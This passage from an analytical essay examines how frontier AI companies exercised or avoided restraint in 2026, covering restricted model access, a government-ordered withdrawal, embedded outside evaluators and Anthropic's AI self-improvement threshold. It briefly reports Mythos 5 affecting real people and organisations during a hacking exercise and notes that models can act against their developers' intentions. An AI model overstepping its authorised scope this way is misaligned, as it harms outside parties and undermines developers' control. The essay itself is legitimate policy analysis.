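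Anthropic later sold much of the same ability more widely through Claude Fable, a line of models with safeguards that block or limit what they can do in dangerous areas. By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but only vetted security teams and life scientists could use the Mythos version. Anthropic had waited, developed a safety tool and then released its product, much as supporters of the self-interest argument would expect.

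However, the danger in this case was mostly misuse. Limiting who can use a model offers less protection when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, because the developer and its chosen partners can still run it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had access to Mythos 5 when it affected real people and organisations during a hacking exercise.

Google also limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon. When Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index in October 2026, only selected users could try it. A limited launch isn't strong evidence of restraint by itself, since companies also limit launches when they want to find faults or lack the computing power to serve everyone.

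### Restraint that governments imposed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption to Mythos 5 and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. The models returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations after the government approved.

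This withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the market. It is not evidence either way about Anthropic's willingness to hold back a model, because the company was trying to get its models back on sale.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Lawfare reports that the company initially limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's concerns, or it may have thought the government would order the limits if it refused. A company that expects its government to step in loses less by being careful, as long as its rivals expect the same treatment, because they then can't gain much by being reckless.

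### Letting outsiders look

Within about five weeks, Anthropic acted on Amodei's September promise about outside evaluators. On 15 October, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

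In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

State laws then in force did not require either company to do this, and both risked embarrassment. Evaluators with this much access can see things that a scorecard based on public reports misses. If they publish their findings, customers, insurers and regulators can respond, so the company loses more by being careless.

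But admitting evaluators costs a company far less than delaying a product. Inspectors from the nuclear industry's institute could give a plant a grade so low that it had to shut down. The AI evaluators can only report what they find, and the company still decides whether to launch. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Evaluators may hesitate to anger a company they depend on for access, even if it doesn't pay them.

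### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's new policy kept one threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. A company reaches it when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve, which is a stricter requirement than doubling researchers' productivity.

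In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on this subject and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions weren't detailed enough, and its results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Anthropic then invited METR to directly investigate the pace of its research. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It published the results on 5 November, including the near-doubling in the models' rate of improvement described earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in computing power as the explanation.

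METR also gave reasons it might be overstating the change. It measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger. METR's figure also didn't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, because METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, while the threshold uses 2018–2024 for comparison.

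Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

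Both reasons are plausible, but it is hard to tell restraint from self-interest, because a company would hide the same evidence whether it wanted only to slow the race or only to protect its lead.

Within days, Anthropic announced that it had reached the AI self-improvement threshold. It had already told investors, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also admitted that it hadn't always noticed past accelerations immediately. On 9 November, it published safety test results for Mythos 5.2 and said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner,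 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

The two statements are consistent because the earlier one describes a single model and the later one describes the direction of the company's research. Anthropic was also more cautious in counting expected progress as well as observed progress than if it had waited for proof.

The announcement didn't require Anthropic to slow down. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 commits Anthropic at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The policy also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to make one unless others do. Anthropic's summaries of its updates through May list no change to these terms, though in April it added a reminder that it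 remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Under the old policy, the same degree of acceleration would have required stricter precautions. If they weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception for when rivals were careless. Critics can say that Anthropic dropped this requirement less than nine months before it would have been needed. Defenders can answer that Anthropic might never have announced reaching the threshold if doing so could have stopped its research. Both may be right, since a rule that penalizes companies for honest disclosure can discourage it.

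Anthropic also had a legal reason to be open. A company selling shares can be sued if it hides serious risks from investors, so a disclosure in a prospectus isn't purely voluntary. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

After METR's assessment, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and take new steps on safety and security. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. It also said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. These are signs that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but they are still mostly plans, and the company had sped up despite Amodei's call for a slower industry.

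### How long voluntary measures last

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, finds that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law. In a foreword, the Indian technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that global systems for managing these risks are immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

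The record on voluntary measures is too short to resolve that dilemma. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and no other company's pledge has faced a clearer test. Anthropic's limits on Mythos models have lasted about eight months, and it has widened access several times in that period. By early December 2026, the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI had been working for only weeks, and neither company had yet had to decide publicly whether to delay a valuable model because of the evaluators' findings.
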